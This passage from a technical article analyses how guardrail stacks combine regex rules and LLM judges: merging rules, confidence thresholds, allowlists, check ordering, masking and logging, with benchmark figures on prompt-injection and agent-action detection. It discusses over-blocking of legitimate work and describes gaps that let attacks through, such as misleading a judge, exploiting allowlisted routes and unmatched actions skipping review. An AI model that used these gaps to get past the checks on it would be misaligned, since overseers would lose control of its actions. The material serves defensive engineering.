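Recall under "all" is low partly because the calculation counts a non-match by the regular expressions as permission, and they fail to match more than 80% of attacks. If the developer encodes a non-match as NotApplicable instead, permit-overrides ignores it and recall returns to the classifier's 82.3%. But the rules then have no effect, because the classifier always returns a verdict. Its permission overrides any denial by a rule, and its denial stands whether or not a rule also denies. Under deny-overrides, the encoding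 of a non-match makes no difference to what gets blocked.

Checks that fail to complete also need a default verdict. AgentTrust returns "review" when it can't reach its judge or can't parse the reply. If the most severe verdict counts, an outage sends every action the judge should have checked to a human reviewer, and most may be harmless.

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, recommend a similar design called "fail-safe union", in which each source can only tighten the verdict and a missing answer counts as a cautious one. They also want systems to record a failed call, a malformed reply, an unclear judgement and a logical unknown as four different results. An operator whose review queue suddenly fills up can then tell a broken connection from a wave of suspicious actions.

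### What the most severe verdict did to AgentTrust

Yang measured what happens when a judge joins a rule layer. In the combined stack, a block by the rules was final. For every other action, DeepSeek-V3 gave a second verdict, and the more severe of the two counted. Yang had expected this to do better than the rules alone on every measure. The results on the 630 scenarios were mixed:

| | Rules alone | Rules and DeepSeek-V3 |
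|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Safe actions flagged | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Verdicts exactly right | 95.4% | 90.5% |

These percentages correspond to 1 missed action instead of 22, and 9 false alarms instead of 4. That is 16 fewer errors, yet the number of correct verdicts fell by 31. The benchmark has 344 dangerous actions and only 188 safe ones, which contradicts Yang's explanation for the fall. Yang says that safe actions outnumber dangerous ones, so the extra false alarms outweigh the avoided misses.

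The other 98 scenarios are the more likely explanation. Their correct verdict is "warn", which lets a moderately risky action run with a caution, and neither error rate counts them. The combined stack got 60 verdicts wrong, of which only 10 were misses or false alarms. Based on the published figures, at most 24 of the other 50 could be dangerous actions that it sent to review instead of blocking. The remaining errors, at least 26, must be among the 98 moderately risky actions, compared with at most 3 under the rules alone. The 4.8% false-alarm rate therefore understates how much more often the stack interrupted legitimate work.

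The merging rule made false positives hard to avoid because a correct "allow" or "warn" from the rules had no effect once the judge returned a stricter verdict. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, tended to flag routine commands when it lacked context, and on its own it flagged 3.2% of the safe actions. With that rate, the formula for "any" predicts a combined false-positive rate of about 5.3%, close to the measured 4.8%.

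Yang recommends using the rules and the judge together where actions are irreversible or touch production data, and the rules alone for interactive developer tools, where each refusal annoys the user. The judge reduced the miss rate by 6.1 points and raised the false-alarm rate by 2.7. Under the break-even formula, if 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, adding the judge is worthwhile when a miss does more harm than about 43 false alarms. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 435 false alarms, even before counting the interrupted "warn" cases. Deleting a production database could well do more harm than 435 unnecessary interruptions, but a mistake in a disposable test environment probably wouldn't.

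Yang also ran a pilot on the 300 scenarios, consulting the judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the added false alarms.

### Letting the judge escalate only when it is confident

In a follow-up paper published a month later, Yang restricted the judge in a different way. The judge returns a confidence score *c* with its verdict, and the merging rule is:

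- If the judge's verdict is more severe than the rules' verdict and *c* is at least τ, apply the judge's verdict.
- Otherwise, apply the rules' verdict.

With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the stack missed 0.9% of the dangerous actions in the same 630 scenarios. The rules alone, which Yang reran for comparison, missed 6.1% this time. Both flagged 2.1% of the safe actions. The stack got 98.3% of the verdicts exactly right. Adding the judge cut the number of misses from 21 to 3 and raised the number of correct verdicts by 18, so there is no sign of the earlier damage to the "warn" cases.

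Yang changed the judge as well as the merging rule, so the difference from the first experiment can't be attributed to the merging rule alone. Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged 1.1% of the safe actions. The bounds for "any" imply that combining it with the rules would have produced between 2.1% and 3.2% false alarms even without a confidence threshold. At least 1.6 points of the 2.7-point difference between the two experiments therefore come from the new judge or its prompt, and at most 1.1 points come from the threshold.

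The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are better evidence that the threshold works. Alone, this judge flagged 37 of the safe actions (19.7%), and a "most severe verdict" rule would have kept all 37 false alarms. With a confidence threshold, the stack made only about 16 errors of any kind in the 630 scenarios, so the threshold must have suppressed more than half of the judge's false alarms.

Yang chose the threshold τ by hand and found that GPT-5.5 needed a stricter value than the Claude models, so operators need to set a new threshold when they change the judge. Yang also reports results at the best operating point for each dataset, which may overstate performance.

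Handschuh and colleagues reject this use of confidence. In their designs, the system stores a model's confidence as a number but accepts the model's statements only on evidence that rules can check, such as a quotation that appears in the source. A guardrail could similarly require the judge to quote the part of a command that makes it dangerous. A rule could then confirm that the quoted text appears in the command, but not that it is dangerous.

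Confidence thresholds also don't help when the rules are unreliable. Yang tested 189 realistic actions unlike those the rules were written for. The rules flagged 22.4% of the safe ones and missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones. The stack got about 78% of the verdicts right, compared with about 85% for the judge alone. The judge could only escalate, so the stack kept every false alarm the rules raised. Yang proposes letting the judge decide on unfamiliar traffic and treating the rules as advice, which would require a reliable way to recognise such traffic.

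### When a rule overrules a judge

Wahi states the case for one-way overrides as a principle: a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, "never the reverse". It comes from a system that repeatedly rewrites the instructions of AI agents to improve their test scores. One model proposes a change, mechanical checks look for forbidden content, and another model reviews the text. If *M* is 1 when the mechanical checks pass and *T* is 1 when the reviewing model approves, the system applies a change only if

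*M* × *T* = 1.

The system applies a change only if it has both approvals. It then reruns the tests and reverts the change if the score has fallen.

The principle exists because text can mislead a model but can't persuade a fixed check to change its result. Temporal gives the same argument for its overrides, citing both prompt injection and hallucination. The argument is most convincing when the rule is itself the policy. If a website bans email addresses in comments, a comment with an email address breaks the policy whatever a model thinks of its tone. But many rules are only rough indicators of harm. A rule that blocks the phrase "turn off the filter", which isn't forbidden in itself, can be wrong in a way that a judge would detect.

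Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds. Two came from conflicting rule files. The instructions given to the proposing model allowed up to three new examples per change, but the mechanical check rejected anything above one. These mistakes did little harm because a rejected proposal only required another attempt, whereas a guardrail that wrongly blocks a customer's message has no built-in retry.

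Six of the 13 were changes that had passed both the mechanical checks and the model's review, and only the repeated tests exposed them. One had lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. A guardrail usually lacks this last safeguard, because it can't undo an action once the result is known.

A wrong rule also limits how much a better judge can help. If Red Hat's 35 patterns were a hard override, the false-alarm rate would be at least 3.3% even with a perfect judge. If Shire and Kim's keyword set were used the same way, the rate on harmless prompts about security would be at least 22.9%.

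Letting the judge cancel a rule's block would remove many of these false alarms, but anyone who could mislead the judge could then get past the rule. A compromise is to send the disputed cases to a person. At Red Hat's rates, if errors are independent and 200 of 10,000 messages are attacks, reviewers would receive about 326 messages that the rules block and the classifier allows, including about 6 attacks. Whether that is practical depends on how quickly a reviewer can clear the rest.

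Overrides that only make verdicts stricter can add false alarms, even inside a single model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and also predicts its harm category and any jailbreak strategy. Either prediction can change "safe" to "unsafe" but not the reverse, so neither can reduce the share of harmful prompts caught. Yet the combination with the best average F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, used the harm categories but not the jailbreak strategies.

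Zaratiana and colleagues also describe an override in the other direction, which counts a model's answer as safe if the classifier detects a refusal. This can prevent false alarms, but a wrongly detected refusal would let a harmful answer through.

An allowlist does the same thing with rules. It approves certain addresses, commands or users, and if its approval is final, the judge's objections no longer count. Suppose an allowlist covers 60% of harmless messages and 5% of attacks, and Red Hat's classifier judges the remainder at its usual error rates. The false-alarm rate falls from 2.3% to 0.4 × 2.3%, or 0.9%. The miss rate rises from 17.7% to

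0.05 + 0.95 × 0.177 = 21.8%.

Among 10,000 messages with 200 attacks, that means 134 fewer false alarms and 8 more misses. An operator might accept this, but the 5% is unlikely to stay fixed, because attackers have a reason to look for approved routes. Yang warns that a harmful request to an approved address can look the same as a routine one, and a rule about destinations then "licenses the attack". Wahi's formula prevents this kind of override, because passing the mechanical checks never cancels the model's rejection.

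An allowlist can still save work without deciding the final verdict. For example, it could lower a case's priority in the review queue or exempt the case from one rule, while the judge continues to check its content.

### A bug in the merging code

Even a sensible merging rule can fail in its implementation. AgentTrust assigns each action a risk level from "none" to "critical" as well as a verdict, and it should report the highest level among the matching rules. Versions up to 0.3 contained a cap that suppressed high and critical matches, so in effect the code computed

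risk = min("medium", highest level among the matching rules).

The fault was hard to see in the verdicts because the software merged them separately from the risk levels. On the 300 scenarios, version 0.3.0 got 94.0% of the verdicts right but only 31.3% of the risk levels. Yang reports that risk accuracy rose to 76.7% in the next release, which didn't have the cap. That release also added 18 rules and fixed the test software, so removing the cap may not explain the whole increase. But a cap that affected all 138 scenarios with a correct level of "high" or "critical" would have limited risk accuracy to 54%, however good the rules were.

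The same fault would have been far more serious if the software had derived its verdicts from the risk levels. Yang's labelling guide maps "medium" to "warn" and "high" to "block", so the cap would have turned blocks into warnings throughout, and AgentTrust lets an action with a warning run.

Testing each rule separately would not have exposed the cap, because each rule returned the correct level. But two layers with five risk levels each give only 25 combinations, so a developer can test the merging code on all of them.

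## Why rules and judges disagree about the same message

When the rules and the judge disagree about a message, one of them may be wrong. Both can also be right by their own standards, because a pattern, a judge's categories and an operator's written policy can define harm differently. A merging rule determines which verdict wins, but it doesn't explain why the verdicts differ.

### Different definitions of harm

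The pattern that blocks the question about a webcam filter only approximates a policy against switching off safety features. It works as written, and it conflicts with the judge because the pattern and the policy differ.

Mismatched category lists cause other conflicts, which a more accurate model wouldn't remove. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists defamation among Llama Guard's categories, but not swearing or competitors' names, which a company might put on its own word list. If a customer writes that a damn update broke the calendar and names the rival product they are moving to, the word list flags the message twice. Llama Guard should answer "safe", which is correct under its categories. A message that falsely accuses a named neighbour of theft could cause the opposite conflict, because it is defamatory but may contain no listed word.

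An operator can add a category to the judge's prompt, but the model may not apply it well. In the discussion thread *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, one of the model's developers warned that Llama Guard 2 might generalise poorly to categories far from ordinary content moderation. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) complains more broadly that providers train guardrails on their own, often vague, principles, which the companies using the guardrails cannot control.

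Matching two lists of categories by name is also unreliable. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets with overlapping labels. Translating the labels directly into a common list introduced errors, so the researchers relabelled the whole collection.

Sometimes a rule and a judge appear to disagree only because of the guardrail's settings. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* describes a service in which operators can set each of 13 Llama Guard categories to flag, ignore or block. If an operator sets "specialised advice" to ignore, the guardrail will let through medical advice that the model has detected. A separate rule against drug doses will then seem to contradict the judge.

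### Different information

Two checks can also disagree because they received different text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to leave out the assistant's reply when Llama Guard checks a user's message, but to include both messages when it checks the reply. The reply "Yes, two should be enough" is harmless after a question about eggs and possibly dangerous after one about sleeping pills. A regular expression that searches only the reply can't distinguish these cases.

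In IBM's OneShield (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each detector runs without access to the others' findings. A separate policy manager receives all the findings and chooses the action. A company might allow people's names and mildly offensive language but want to block any hateful sentence that names someone. Neither the name detector nor the hate detector can apply that policy alone. Because detection is separate from action, the name detector also doesn't have to classify names as harmful or harmless.

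### Judges that barely use the rule in their prompt

A judge given the same rule text as the rule layer may still apply a different definition, because it may not use the text. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that check compliance with regulations depend on the rule text. Suppose a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept some for 400 days. A guard model flags the violation, but it also flags the same case when the rule is missing or unrelated.

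Some of the models in the audit, such as Llama Guard 3, worked from fixed categories and never received the rule, so their results are weak evidence about judges that do. Latent Policy Guard takes the operator's policy as input. The researchers replaced the violated clause with one that permitted the same conduct. The model correctly located the relevant clause 91–95% of the time but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

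To rule out shortcuts, the researchers built a benchmark of 200 sets of four cases, in which two rules each apply to the same two scenarios. A set might look like this:

| | Company kept the data for 400 days | Company kept the data for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete within 90 days" | Violation | Compliant |
| "Keep for at least 90 days" | Compliant | Violation |

A detector that ignores the rule gives both cases in a column the same verdict, so it cannot get all four right. Random guessing would get all four right in 6.25% of the sets. Latent Policy Guard did so in 1%, and a general chat model that had to answer in a single token did so in none. When the same chat model could reason step by step, it succeeded on about 74% of a sample of 40 sets. Reasoning took more computation, and the researchers tried only one prompt, so the result mainly shows that a model can solve the task.

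A follow-up, *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), measured how often a verdict depends on the rule:

rule sensitivity = share of cases in which verdict(case, rule) ≠ verdict(case, altered rule).

Given the correct rule, four general-purpose models were right in 90–92% of cases drawn from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Deleting the rule changed 5–8% of their verdicts, replacing it with an unrelated rule changed 8–12%, and reversing its obligations changed 6–14%. Llama Guard 3, with the rule inserted as a custom category, changed about 1% of its verdicts in response to these changes and was right only 51% of the time, because it called nearly every case compliant.

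These figures probably understate how well models can use a rule. In many cases the answer was obvious without the rule, and the prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the relevant part. On another dataset, where the rule was a statement about a contract, the same alterations changed 32% of one model's verdicts. In cases where deleting the rule turned a right answer into a wrong one, replacing the rule changed 73–100% of the verdicts. This shows that models sometimes rely on the rule, although the researchers selected those cases because the verdict had depended on it.

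This kind of judge will often agree with the rule layer as long as the operator's policy matches common expectations. If the operator extends the limit for keeping data from 90 to 500 days, the rule layer applies the new limit immediately, while the judge may keep flagging 400 days as too long. In the follow-up, making the judge quote the relevant clause before answering did not significantly improve any of the five models, and one lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on the cases least sensitive to the rule.

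### Exceptions and conditions

Real policies also contain rules that depend on one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply such rules. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model must name exactly the rules that the conversation violates.

The easiest policies contain only independent rules. The next level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. In one privacy example, a user who wants to collect location data says the data is only for research. That triggers a requirement for written consent, so an otherwise acceptable answer breaks the policy. The hardest policies express similar rules in terms of an invented framework, so that models can't rely on what they learned in training.

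The table shows the share of conversations for which each model named exactly the right set of rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is OpenAI's guard model for operator-written policies.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
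| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This scoring is strict, and longer policies give a model more chances to fail. If a model judges each of *n* rules correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right with probability

*q*ⁿ.

The policies average 16 rules at the first level and 29 at the second. GPT-5.5's scores correspond to a *q* of about 96% at both levels, so the longer list alone could explain its drop from 54% to 35%. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, *q* falls from 94% to 87%, which suggests that the dependencies themselves caused errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time, with the related rules already sorted out, its *q* at the second level was 97%, so it could apply single rules but had difficulty combining them.

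The scores are probably out of date because newer models have replaced those in the test, but the types of error may last longer. GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword and overlooked that the chatbot was quoting or denying a claim. A common mistake with exceptions was to apply one because a single phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Code that implements an exception avoids this mistake if it receives the right facts.

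### Clinicians' rules compared with a judge

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a guardrail for mental-health chatbots that separates the facts from the rules. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the content of four checks on a chatbot's reply:

- In a crisis, or when the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 (the US crisis line) or 911.
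- If the user's problem is at least moderately severe, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give numeric targets or approve of the behaviour.

Llama-3.3-70B reads the conversation and answers 16 factual questions, such as how distressed the user is and whether the reply suggests a professional. A text search for 988 or 911 overrides one of the answers. The search accepts the number alone, so a reply about a Porsche 911 would match. Fixed rules then map the answers to one of four outcomes: pass, add a referral, block and show crisis resources, or block.

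For comparison, the same model judged the same 294 conversations directly, with the same rule text but without the text search result. The two methods agreed on only 104 conversations (35.4%). Random variation didn't cause the disagreement, since the judge gave identical answers in three runs.

| | Extracted facts and fixed rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number that the reply already contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
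| False alarms on the crisis-number check | 39 of 81 (48%) | 23 of 81 (28%) |
| Misses on the crisis-number check | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies in plainly harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The 55 conversations in the first row are the largest class of disagreement. The fixed rules couldn't make this error, because they had the result of the text search. But the judge had the reply itself, and when the same model answered the factual questions, it found a recognised crisis number in 54 of the 55 replies. It could evidently find the number but failed to take it into account when giving a verdict. When the judge was allowed to explain its reasons, it still made the demand in 54 conversations. Explanations helped more with the check on self-harm and disordered eating, where the judge's findings of a violation fell from 106 to 35.

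The judge raised fewer false alarms. Lyu and colleagues measured these against the clinicians' labels, which are imperfect. The two clinicians agreed on whether the crisis-number check was relevant for 80 of 94 messages, and the more experienced clinician's label usually decided the rest. Both methods missed the same number of violations, but there were only 13 violations, too few to show that the methods are equally safe.

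Much of the fixed rules' caution came from assuming the more dangerous answer whenever the model couldn't determine a fact. The effect became clear when the team revised both the rules and the wording of the factual questions. On 500 test conversations that the team had not used for the revision, blocked replies rose from 30 to 80.

Because the team had kept the extracted facts, it could test the two changes separately. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes. Applying the old rules to the new facts raised the number of blocked replies from 30 to 74. The change in fact extraction therefore accounted for 44 of the 50 additional blocks.

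The revision had narrowed the definition of acute distress. After that, the model often returned "undetermined" where it had previously returned "no", and the default treated "undetermined" as a crisis. Treating undetermined facts as harmless would have reduced blocked replies to 24, while sending every conversation with such a fact to a human reviewer would have required 431 reviews. An operator who looked for the cause of the extra blocks only in the rules would have found almost nothing.

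### What a disagreement can reveal

A disagreement can point to a stale rule, an error by the judge or an ambiguous policy. A rule becomes stale when the policy or the world changes, such as when a company buys a competitor but forgets to remove the competitor's name from the word list. The 55 unnecessary demands for a crisis number are judge errors, because no reading of the rule supports them.

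Lyu and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the policy through the clinicians' labels for one message in a pilot. The policy didn't say whether harm to oneself included self-injury without suicidal intent, so retraining the judge on it wouldn't have settled the question. One clinician decided in writing that conversations about such self-injury should require a crisis number, and the team added this to the rules.

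Disagreements may come from ambiguity more often than from error. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) examined 6,760 cases in which a moderation model and Reddit's human moderators disagreed. The written rules could support the model's decision in 80.6% of these cases, either because the moderator had enforced an unwritten norm or because the rules allowed both decisions.

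In a separate test on 37,286 decisions from one Reddit community, another language model rated 18.2% of cases as ambiguous when given only the rules' titles, and 7.4% when given the full text with examples and exceptions. People checked only 30 cases, so the exact shares are uncertain. The disagreements were also between a model and people, and a regular expression might produce a different mix. Still, this test suggests that an operator can remove some disagreements by writing a more detailed policy.

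### Diagnosing one disputed reply

Suppose a user writes to the mental-health chatbot, "My girlfriend left me and I can't take it anymore." The chatbot replies sympathetically and suggests a counsellor, but it doesn't give a crisis number. The fixed rules block the reply, while the judge lets it pass.

The maintainer starts with the record of the block. It shows that the crisis-number check found a violation, and that "acute distress" was undetermined and therefore counted as present. The other three crisis signals, such as a mention of lethal means, are absent, and the conversation isn't about self-harm. The guardrail computes severity as

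- crisis, if any crisis signal is present;
- otherwise, the higher of the user's distress and impairment in daily life.

Next, the maintainer changes acute distress to "absent" and runs the rules again. If distress is moderate and impairment is mild, severity falls from crisis to moderate. A moderate case requires only a referral, which the reply contains, so the outcome becomes "pass". The dispute therefore depends entirely on whether acute distress is present.

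The written policy is clear that "I can't take it anymore" counts as a crisis signal when it refers to the person's life, but not when it refers to a breakup. The rule matches the policy. The fault is in how the fact was extracted, so the maintainer should correct the wording of the question used to extract it and leave the rule unchanged.

The judge's verdict was right, but it may not have depended on the policy. To find out, the maintainer can reverse the sentence about breakups in the judge's prompt and run the message again. If the judge still lets the reply pass, it probably relied on its training and could fail when the policy is less intuitive.

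The diagnosis would be different if the user had written only "She left. I can't take it anymore", because the clinicians themselves might disagree about what "it" meant. The maintainer would then need a decision from them before changing the rules or the judge.

### What a log of final decisions leaves out

A log that records only "blocked" can't be used to study disagreements between rules and judges, because it doesn't show which check flagged the message. Suppose Red Hat's regular expressions and its classifier both check every message, and either can block it. With 200 attacks among 10,000 messages and independent errors, the stack would block about 716 messages, but both checks would flag only about 35 of these. The two checks would therefore disagree on about 95% of the blocked messages.

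*Guarded Commits* (2026) shows how more detailed records can locate a fault. In a translation workflow, a cache and a rule allowed some machine translations to skip human review. The automatic decision differed from the human one in about 42% of the skipped cases. Separate records for each mechanism put the figure at about 32% for the cache alone and 63% for the cases added by the rule. The rule checked glossary terms, length and structure, which do not reveal awkward phrasing. A keyword search linked only 13.8% of all the disagreements to specific faults such as awkward phrasing, so the records identified the responsible rule more clearly than the reasons it failed.

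A useful log entry would contain the matching pattern, the judge's score, each layer's verdict, the text each layer received, any extracted facts, and the version of the rule or prompt. It would also contain the model's version, since Cloudflare warns that it may update the model behind its service.

The log also needs a separate value for a check that never ran. If a rule blocks a message before the judge receives it, the maintainer could mistake an empty field for the judge's approval and count a disagreement that never happened.

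## The order in which checks run

Suppose a stack has two checks, *A* and *B*. If both receive the same text *x*, both run to the end, and the merging rule treats them alike, swapping them changes nothing:

merge(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*)) = merge(*B*(*x*), *A*(*x*)).

Under "block if any layer blocks" or "the most severe verdict counts", the order of checks doesn't affect the result unless one check changes the text before another receives it, or its verdict ends the process before the other runs. Most stacks do at least one of these things, usually to save time or to protect personal data.

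In Red Hat's small test, for example, the classifier blocked all three attacks that the regular expressions caught and three more, and it allowed the four harmless prompts that the regular expressions blocked. The two checks could be combined so that only a block ends the process, as in NeMo Guardrails, or so that an "allow" from the classifier also ends it.

| What ends the process | Blocked with regular expressions first | Blocked with classifier first |
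|---|---|---|
| A block by either check | 6 attacks, 4 harmless prompts | 6 attacks, 4 harmless prompts |
| A block by either check, or an "allow" from the classifier | 6 attacks, 4 harmless prompts | 6 attacks, no harmless prompts |

In the second design, swapping the order of the checks changes 4 of the 13 decisions. With the classifier first, the regular expressions never run, because the classifier always returns a verdict that ends the process. That happens to help on these prompts, but a developer who reordered the checks for some other reason could disable the rule layer without noticing.

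### Stopping at the first block

Short-circuiting means stopping at the first decisive verdict. Since version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails, developers can configure several self-check rails, each with its own prompt and model. The toolkit runs them in the listed order and stops when one blocks. If only a block can end the checks early and one block is enough to reject a message, the order can't change whether the message gets through, but it does change how long the checks take and what gets recorded.

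Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the times two checks take, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the shares of messages they block. Running the first check first takes *t*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*t*₂ on average, while the reverse order takes *t*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*t*₁. The first check should therefore go first if

*t*₁/*b*₁ < *t*₂/*b*₂.

A fast check that rarely blocks messages may belong second. In Red Hat's large benchmark, the regular expressions took a median of 13.7 milliseconds and the classifier 45.2. If 2% of traffic is harmful, the regular expressions would block about 3.6% of messages and the classifier about 3.9%. Treating the medians as averages, the stack takes about 57 milliseconds per message with the regular expressions first and 58 with the classifier first. Even if the classifier took one second, putting the regular expressions first would save only about 35 milliseconds per message.

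The order of the checks has a larger effect on the record. In the small test, whichever check runs first is recorded as catching the three obvious attacks. When the regular expressions run first, the classifier gives no verdict on 7 of the 13 prompts, which makes its error rate harder to monitor.

Stopping at an escalation can change the decision. Suppose a rule would send a message to a human reviewer and the judge would block it. If the stack stops at the first decisive verdict, it sends the message to the reviewer when the rule runs first and blocks it when the judge runs first. A stack meant to apply the most severe verdict from its checks can safely stop early only when a check returns the most severe verdict possible.

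### When no match counts as clearance

To save model calls, some stacks consult the judge only when the rules find something suspicious. In Yang's pseudocode for AgentTrust, the judge receives an action only if the rules return "review" or "warn". If an action matches no rule, AgentTrust allows it by default and the judge never receives it.

This puts a floor under the miss rate. Let *s* be the share of harmful cases that the rules allow without consulting the judge, *a* the share they pass to the judge, and *m* the judge's miss rate on the cases it receives. Then

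miss rate = *s* + *a* × *m*.

A better judge reduces only the second term. If Red Hat's regular expressions decided which prompts the classifier received, *s* would be 83.5%, and so would the miss rate, even with a perfect classifier. Running the real classifier on every prompt gives a miss rate of 17.7%. Although the code that merges the verdicts wouldn't show it, the routing in effect replaces "block if any layer blocks" with "block only if all layers block", because a prompt is now blocked only if it matches a regular expression and the classifier also flags it.

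AgentTrust's rules cover their subject far better than those patterns do. Yang's pilot with this routing kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, so most of the dangerous actions that the judge could catch had at least triggered a warning. But the rules already fitted the pilot's scenarios, and an unfamiliar kind of action is more likely to match no rule.

Yang treats "no match means allow" as an explicit contract and has five automated tests for it. Each runs a harmless command, such as listing a folder or showing a file. The tests confirm that routine work gets through but can't measure how many harmful actions get through by the same route.

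The pseudocode has a second routing condition that is easier to overlook. AgentTrust tracks sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time but are dangerous together, and an alert about such a sequence raises the action's risk level. If the rules have returned "warn", the alert also keeps the action from going to the judge, presumably because the danger already seems clear. But the pseudocode never makes the verdict stricter in response to the alert, so the action could run with a warning. Yang's illustration of the feature shows a block instead, which suggests that the pseudocode omits a step.

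### Confidence cascades

A regular expression either matches or doesn't, so its result can't distinguish a clearly harmless message from an unfamiliar one. A confidence cascade selects cases for a slower check using a classifier's score, which can make that distinction at least roughly.

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, built a cascade for Chinese-language questions about law and compliance, many of which contain alarming terms for legitimate reasons. The fast check combines regular expressions, word statistics and a small classifier on an ordinary processor. The slow check is a model with 322 million parameters on a Huawei chip designed for neural networks. If the fast check gives a probability *p* that a message is harmful, its confidence is

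*c* = the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

When the fast check's confidence *c* is at least the threshold θ, its verdict stands. Otherwise, the larger model's verdict replaces it. The larger model can therefore correct both false alarms and misses, but only when the fast check was unsure.

Chen first compared thresholds offline on 635 questions, using features computed in advance:

| Threshold θ | Sent to the larger model | Correct verdicts | False-alarm rate | Average time |
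|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 97.2% | 2.5% | 10.5 ms |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.3% | 2.5% | 11.5 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.6% | 0% | 14.3 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.6% | 0% | 17.4 ms |
| 1.00 | 100% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 21.8 ms |

A threshold of 0.80 is the best compromise here, since a higher one takes more time and improves results very little. But the deployed cascade uses 0.70, which Chen selected on separate validation data, with a limit on response time and an extra penalty for false alarms.

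The live timings suggest why the two values differ. Without precomputed features, the fast check takes 38.9 milliseconds instead of 10.5. Passing a question on adds 28.8 milliseconds for communication and 21.8 for the larger model, or about 50.6 in total. The offline averages fit a calculation in which a question sent to the larger model costs 21.8 milliseconds altogether, as if it had skipped the fast check. If *e* is the share passed on, the live average is

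38.9 + *e* × 50.6 milliseconds.

At a setting of 0.80, which sent 33.7% of questions to the larger model offline, the cascade would take about 56 milliseconds per question on average. That is above the 50 milliseconds Chen gives as a typical limit, and slower than sending every question straight to the larger model, which would take about 51. The cascade saves time only while *e*, the share of questions sent to the larger model, stays below 23%. In the live test at 0.70, the fast check sent 7 of 130 questions to the larger model, and the average time was 41.6 milliseconds.

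The lower threshold loses most of the accuracy benefit. In the offline test, the fast check alone raised six false alarms on 238 harmless questions. The cascade also raised six at a threshold of 0.70, but none at 0.80. The live test had no false alarms, but it contained only 48 harmless questions, and a system that raises false alarms on 2.5% of harmless questions would get through 48 without one about 29% of the time.

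A cascade also depends on the fast check having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The conventional classifier on which the fast check is based had an average gap of 13 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. On a broader safety test, it was right only 53% of the time. Any errors it made with high confidence would never reach the larger model.

### Normalising before or after matching

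Normalisation creates an ordering problem inside the rule layer. Suppose one rule looks for US Social Security numbers written with hyphens, and a normaliser deletes punctuation. If the normaliser runs first and discards the original text, the rule finds nothing. If the rules run first, this one finds the number, but rules that need normalised text don't get it.

AgentTrust avoids the choice because its rules check the original command as well as the rewritten versions.

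In Yang's pseudocode, the judge receives the original action and its context, but not the rewritten versions that the rules check. If a rule matched one of those versions, the judge would have to work out that version for itself. A developer could add the versions to the judge's prompt, though this would make the input longer.

### Masking before judging

Masking replaces personal details with a label, often so that they never reach an outside service. It can also remove evidence that a judge needs. Suppose a shop's chatbot masks dates of birth and has a judge that blocks attempts by minors to buy alcohol. A user writes, "I was born on 4 May 2012. Which of your branches deliver beer?" If the judge runs first, it can work out the user's age and block the request. If the mask runs first, the judge receives "I was born on [DATE]" and cannot tell that the user is a minor.

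Running the judge before the mask can be wrong too. Suppose another judge blocks messages containing personal data, and a user writes, "You can reach me on 555-0142. When will my order arrive?" The judge blocks this message if it runs before the phone number is masked, even though the chatbot could safely answer the masked version. An operator with both policies would want the age check before the mask and the personal-data check after it, provided the age check runs on a system that is allowed to receive dates of birth.

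In NeMo Guardrails, the order depends partly on which of two engines runs the rails. LLMRails is the older and more flexible engine. NVIDIA introduced IORails, which is built for speed, in version 0.21.0 as an option for a few safety rails. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, IORails now supports 59 of the toolkit's 78 built-in flows, the entries a developer lists in a configuration. It runs rails that rewrite text before rails that check it, and reruns the remaining rails on the rewritten text.

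An example in NVIDIA's configuration guide lists a self-check judge first and a mask for sensitive data last. Under LLMRails, the judge receives the original message. If a developer kept only those two input rails, the configuration would qualify for IORails, and the judge would receive the masked message. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* explains that the recommended entry point chooses the engine automatically, so adding or removing an unrelated feature, such as a check on retrieved passages, could change what the judge receives. A developer who needs the judge to run first can explicitly require LLMRails.

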